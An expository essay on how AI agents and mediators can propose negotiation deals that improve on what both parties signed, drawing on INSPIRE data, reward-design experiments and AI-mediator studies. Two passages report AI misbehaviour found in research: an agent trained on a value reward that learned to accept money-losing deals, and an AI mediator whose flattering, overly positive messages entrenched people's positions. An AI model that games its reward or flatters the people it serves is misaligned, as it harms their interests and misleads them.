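An agent can let two parties sign the deal they would have reached anyway, then propose a better one that either can refuse. If both judge the new deal correctly, neither can lose by considering it. Yet *Negotiating Inefficient Compromises* (Cray and Kersten, 1999) reports that when an online negotiation system invited 318 people to improve their deals, only 66 tried. An agent may therefore find it as hard to get people to consider a better deal as to find one.

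### Acceptance as a minimum requirement

An agent that maximizes acceptance can stop at an even split, because people may accept the split almost as readily as the trade. It can avoid this by using predicted acceptance only to rule deals out:

1. Predict the deal that the parties would probably sign on their own.
2. List the deals that both sides would prefer to it.
3. Remove any deal that either side is too unlikely to accept.
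4. Propose the remaining deal with the largest gain.

A model that imitates people is useful for the first step because it should predict an ordinary compromise well. For A and B, it would predict the 50/50 split. Four of their 27 possible deals are better for both: 55/55, 70/70, 75/75 and 80/80. On the steeper acceptance curve used earlier, all four are almost certain to be acceptable, so the agent proposes 80/80, which has the largest gain.

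The second step protects the weaker party. On the gentler curve, the 90/45 deal has a 73% chance of acceptance, so an agent acting for A might choose it if the minimum were 70%. But B would do worse than under the split, so the second step keeps the deal off the list.

The right minimum chance of acceptance depends on what happens after a refusal. In the earlier example, the model with little data estimated a 0.36 chance of acceptance for the trade and 0.77 for the split. Suppose a refusal ends the talks and leaves each side with an alternative worth 40 points. The split adds 20 points to their combined total if accepted, or about 15 on average. The trade adds 80 if accepted, or about 29 on average. The trade is the better proposal whenever its chance of acceptance is above about 19%, so a minimum of 50% would wrongly exclude it. If a refusal only returns the parties to a deal they have already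 signed, the agent hardly needs a minimum.

People can also search for better deals themselves if they can see which ones the other side might accept. In *From Overload to Convergence* (Parmar and Silpasuwanchai, 2026), people negotiated a property rental with an AI. Without help, their performance held steady up to three issues and then declined. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai then added a display of the estimated probability of agreement, which showed the range of mutually acceptable deals narrowing as the talks went on. In an experiment with 32 people, the display improved their results and efficiency without shifting value from one side to the other. The study was small, and it is not yet known how well such a display works between two people.

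If the parties can settle an issue anywhere along a range, an agent can't list every deal, but it can start from the likely deal and move in small steps that benefit both. Suppose a step moves delivery towards A's preference by a fraction x of the range and payment towards B's by a fraction y. A gains 70x − 20y points and B gains 70y − 20x, so both gain as long as each move is less than 3.5 times the other. *How to Select Fair Improving Directions in a Negotiation Model* (Ehtamo, Verkama and Hämäläinen, 1999) describes a mediator's procedure for continuous issues that ends in a Pareto-efficient deal under fairly general assumptions.

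### Improving a deal after the parties sign it

In *Post-settlement settlements*, the negotiation analyst Howard Raiffa gave a name to the idea of revisiting a deal that the parties have already made. As Bazerman describes it, the negotiators hire a third party to look for an agreement that is better for both, and either negotiator can veto the new agreement and keep the original.

Suppose A and B sign the even split, and the agent then proposes the 80/80 trade. If the agent has their weights right, each gains 30 points and both agree. But suppose A's true weights are 30 for delivery, 60 for payment and 10 for location. The new deal gives A its delivery date and the shared location, worth 30 + 10 = 40 points, so A vetoes it and keeps the split, which is worth 50.

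The agent can also infer from the veto that it has probably misjudged A. It could then propose leaving delivery and payment as they are and moving the handover to the location both want. That is worth 55 to each side under either set of weights. However, if the agent always tries again after a veto, people may refuse a good proposal in the hope of a better one. The agent can discourage this by starting with its best proposal and offering only smaller gains afterwards.

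Using the signed deal as a minimum also makes some lies less profitable. In the last section, A gained 10 points by lying to a mediator about its weights and getting the 90/45 deal. If both have already signed the split, the mediator can tell from B's honest report that this deal would give B less than the split, and rules it out. The only improvement the mediator can find is the shared location, so A gets 55 points by lying instead of the 80 it would get by being honest. This protection weakens when the parties have finer choices. If they could settle payment anywhere along the range, the same lie would get A about 89 points and leave B with exactly 50.

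### How large a gain to require

A veto protects A only if A notices that the new deal is worse. Outside the laboratory A may be unsure, so the agent should look for gains large enough to remain gains even if the agent's estimates are somewhat wrong.

When A moves from the split to the trade, it gains half the value of delivery and location and loses half the value of payment. Since A's weights add up to 100, its gain is

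(w₁ + w₃ − w₂)/2 = 50 − w₂

The trade therefore helps A whenever payment makes up less than half of A's total weight. A gains 30 points if payment has a weight of 20, but loses 10 points if it has a weight of 60.

If the agent requires an estimated gain of at least 15 points, it proposes the trade only when its estimate of A's payment weight is 35 or less. A then loses only if the estimate is more than 15 points too low. This margin would not have prevented the mistake in the example, where the agent estimated the weight at 20 and it was really 60. For an error that large, A has to rely on the veto.

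People's own reports of their priorities can be a source of error. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, participants ranked their priorities before and after the dispute, and the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.58. A mediator that recorded the first answers perfectly could still have worked from priorities that people no longer held.

The margin should be larger for deals whose value is less certain. Suppose the agent's errors about A's gain follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. A deal with an estimated gain of 5 points would leave A worse off about 31% of the time, compared with about 7% for a deal with an estimated gain of 15. But a fixed margin of 15 would rule out moving the handover to the shared location, which gains each side only 5 points. That change is fairly safe because the agent only has to be right about which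 location each side prefers.

An agent that searches more deals also needs a larger margin. If 100 deals offer no real gain and the agent's errors about them are independent, the best-looking one will appear to offer a gain of about 25 points on average. In practice the errors are correlated because they come from the same few weights, so the exaggeration should be smaller. But the deal with the highest estimate is still likely to be worth less than estimated.

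### Trying unfamiliar offers

In the earlier example, an acceptance model that had rarely seen the trade needed 25 acceptances from each side before it ranked the trade first. A developer could collect these by having the agent propose the trade to a small share of pairs. If that share were 5% and everyone who saw the trade accepted it, this would take about 500 pairs like A and B.

Suppose the agent makes each pair an unfamiliar offer before anyone has signed, four in five of these offers fail, and one failure in ten makes the parties break off talks. When talks break down, A and B together lose 20 points compared with the split, so the average loss is 0.8 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.6 points per pair. If each successful offer adds 60 points, the average gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12 points per pair. The offers are worthwhile on average, but the pairs whose talks collapse bear the losses and get none of the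 gains.

Waiting until the parties have signed removes most of this risk, because they keep their deal if they refuse the new one. They still spend time on the proposal, and someone might misread a bad package and accept it. Poor proposals can also make people trust the agent less. In *Bridging the Gap* (not the survey with the same short title), which is about an animated mediator for face-to-face talks, Raz Lin and colleagues argue that a mediator has to propose solutions people find relevant, or it will lose their focus and trust.

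A developer can therefore limit the experiments to packages that the agent predicts will help both sides, and tell people when a proposal is unusual and the agent has low confidence in it. Offers of money for something people hold sacred are poor experiments because the offer itself can do harm. An expert could also judge unfamiliar moves first, as Kwon and colleagues proposed for training, which would spare the parties some bad offers.

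Experimenting on a simulated partner does the parties no harm, but the agent learns what the simulation accepts, which may differ from what people accept. The agent also has to come up with the trade by itself. A common training method has the agent attempt each negotiation eight times and reinforces the attempts that scored above average. If the agent proposes the trade in 1% of attempts, about 92% of the groups of eight will contain no example of it.

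### Training on what deals are worth

Developers can also reward an agent for the value of the deals it reaches, instead of training it to copy people or win acceptance. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, from April 2026, compared imitation with this kind of reward in price negotiations. The researchers first trained two sizes of the open model Qwen3 on negotiations that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had conducted with itself. They then had the trained models bargain against GPT-4.1, using the eight-attempt method. The reward was

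R = 0.5 × valid commands + 0.5 × commands that ran + 0.5 × consistent offers + share of the gain

Each term runs from 0 to 1. The first two reward the agent for using the software correctly. The third penalizes contradictions, such as accepting a worse offer than one it refused earlier. The last is the agent's own share of the difference between the buyer's and seller's limits, and is zero if there is no deal.

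The table shows how the two stages worked against each other when the larger model sold to GPT-4.1. It covers negotiations in which a profitable deal was possible.

| Stage of training | Negotiations ending in a deal | Seller's share of the gain in those deals |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 97.3% | 39.4% |
| After imitation | 49.3% | More than half |
| After imitation and reward | 99.0% | 40.2% |

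The seller learned from imitation to hold out for better prices, but it lost half its deals. The highest share of the gain that the study reports for imitating sellers in any price range is 68%. Even if the seller had earned that share in its remaining deals, it would have earned about 34% of all the gain available, less than the 38% it earned before training. The reward restored the deals but removed the improvement in price.

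The researchers trace this reversal to the last term of the reward, which is zero both when an agent sensibly walks away and when it accepts a deal that loses money. An agent might therefore earn something by closing a deal, but never by walking away. When the smaller model was the seller and no price suited both sides, it still made a deal with another OpenAI model, o3-mini, 4% of the time before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after the reward stage. The researchers suggest an explicit penalty for bad deals. For A, a deal worth 35 points should score −5, because walking away is worth 40.

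These results show that an agent rewarded for value can still learn to close deals too readily. They can't show whether it would learn to find trades, because they come from bargaining over price alone. If a buyer would pay up to $100 and a seller would accept as little as $60, any price in between produces a joint gain of $40, so an agent rewarded for joint value would only have to reach a deal. The researchers leave negotiations over several issues to future work.

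For A and B, the choice of reward would matter more. If the reward is the two sides' total gain over no deal, the split scores 20, the 90/45 deal 55 and the trade 80. The trade scores highest, but an agent that hadn't found it would learn to prefer the 90/45 deal to the split. If the reward is the smaller of the two sides' gains, the split scores 10, the 90/45 deal 5 and the trade 40, and the agent can't raise its reward by taking points from B.

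Outside the laboratory, the developer also has to find out what a deal was worth. B might deliver late, or paying early might cost A more than it expected. The developer may not learn this for months, but knows at once whether an offer was accepted. This is a practical reason to keep using acceptance in training, even though it is a poor substitute for value.

### Do people take the improvement?

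The best evidence on post-settlement settlements comes from INSPIRE, the online system that Cray and Kersten studied. People from many countries and professions played either a bicycle parts maker or a bicycle company, and negotiated price, delivery, payment time and returns, with 180 possible deals. Participants chose their own priorities, which the system turned into scores. If a signed deal was inefficient, the system showed both sides up to five efficient alternatives and invited them to keep negotiating, with the signed deal as the minimum for each side.

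Of 528 people who reached a deal, 318 had an inefficient one. About 21% of these tried to improve it, but 39.4% of those who tried still did not choose an efficient deal. So about 40 people, or one in eight of those who could have gained, chose an efficient deal. Some of the others may have wanted an improvement that their partner refused.

About 65% of the people who declined rated the scores extremely or very useful, compared with 60% of those who continued, so people did not decline because they thought the scores were useless. The difference between the groups could be due to chance. How friendly the other side seemed also made no difference. People were more likely to continue if they had sent more offers, or more offers with a message attached, but the total number of messages did not matter.

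Cray and Kersten suggest that exchanging offers and arguments builds momentum. They also consider another explanation, that people who struggled to reach a deal were less satisfied with it and had more reason to reopen it. Nobody assigned participants to send more offers or explain them, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

*Rational Inefficient Compromises in Negotiation* (Kersten and Mallory, 1998) discusses several reasons people refuse a better deal, including fairness, distrust of computer-generated deals and a wish to be finished. Someone who was content to negotiate through a computer may begin to distrust it when it proposes a different deal after a hard negotiation. A compassionate person may refuse to press an advantage and give a reason that no earlier question about priorities would have revealed.

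Korhonen and colleagues suggest that a deal that looks inefficient may be efficient once such concerns count as issues. Kersten and Mallory point out that this could explain away every refusal, because one can always add an issue afterwards that makes the chosen deal the best one. They conclude that software should help people compare deals and notice their own inconsistencies instead of promoting a solution.

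INSPIRE's uptake may have been low partly because people had to return to a negotiation they thought was over and look through several alternatives. An agent could instead show one finished deal beside the signed one and ask for a yes or no. If reopening the talks feels as bad as losing 10 points, A will ignore an improvement of 5 points but consider one of 30. Cray and Kersten do not report how much people stood to gain, and many may have had little reason to continue. The data are also from the 1990s, when few people had any experience of advice from a computer.

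### Mediators that suggest packages

In newer experiments, the suggestions come during the conversation, before the parties sign anything. In the jersey dispute described earlier, *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* found that as the room for trade grew, the human sellers' own points rose more with GPT-5 as mediator than with a human mediator. Unlike the result for joint points, this result was statistically significant.

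Some of GPT-5's messages offered a choice. In one, the buyer could either get a refund for the returned jersey, much like the proposal described earlier, or apologize in return for a removed review and a 20% store credit. Store credit was not among the settlement terms the researchers had listed, so GPT-5 was also suggesting terms of its own.

Angry people may fail to reach a deal even when they agree on its main terms. In one dispute, a human mediator suggested that the buyer return the jersey for a refund. The seller agreed but also wanted the buyer to take down a review and apologize. The buyer accepted the exchange but refused to apologize. The seller then said they did not negotiate with such customers, and the dispute ended without a deal.

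GPT-5 may also have calmed the sellers. Another language model scored the emotions in their messages just before and after each intervention. Negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale of 0 to 1 after GPT-5 intervened, but didn't change significantly after human mediators did. These scores are a rough measure, since they agreed moderately with human ratings of anger but not with ratings of fear. The experiment also can't show whether sellers accepted better deals because they were calmer.

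Being agreeable can make people less willing to trade. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* examined conversations in which a mediator prepares each side before they meet. Affirming language appeared in 36.6% of the AI's messages, compared with 18.9% of human mediators' messages, and users often called the AI "too positive". On average, people rated the issues as slightly more important after talking to the AI (+0.20) and less important after talking to a human (−0.36).

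The researchers took this as a sign of entrenchment and rewrote the AI's instructions to make it challenge people more. If A leaves such a conversation convinced that both delivery and payment terms are vital, it will be less willing to give up the payment terms. An agent that flatters each side in private may therefore make them less likely to accept the trade it later proposes.

### Does a neutral source help?

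People mark down proposals that come from an opponent, and a mediator avoids this problem. But being neutral is not always enough to win trust. *From the Field to the Laboratory*, by Putnam, Olekalns and colleagues, describes a 1994 experiment by Arad and Carnevale on the conflict over Jerusalem. Students saw a proposal that either favoured Israel or was even-handed, and the researchers attributed it to the president of the American Jewish Congress, the president of the Arab League or the Swiss prime minister. Pro-Israeli students trusted the source more when the proposal favoured their side, while students with no side trusted it more when the proposal was even-handed.

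This could help the 80/80 trade. Under the fixed-pie bias, each side thinks the trade favours it, so each may trust the mediator who proposed it. But A may also wonder why B would agree, and suspect a catch.

Neutral parties can misjudge a negotiation too. In *How the Quality of Third Parties' Settlement Solutions Are Affected*, observers watched videotaped negotiations and then recommended a settlement. Their recommendations were most efficient when the negotiators appeared to get on well and the observers believed this was genuine. An agent that reads transcripts could also misjudge a negotiation if it takes hostility as a sign that the sides' interests conflict.

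Explaining why the other side gains might remove A's suspicion. The agent could tell A that B can offer early delivery because B cares more about early payment, and show how the new deal compares with the signed one for each side. The closest evidence comes from INSPIRE, where sending messages with offers was linked to willingness to continue, but the negotiators wrote those messages themselves and did not necessarily explain anyone's gain. A direct test would show everyone the same improvement and give a random half the explanation.

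This kind of explanation also reveals B's priorities, which A could use to demand better payment terms as well, so the agent should get B's permission first. It may do better to say only that B prefers the new deal to the old one.
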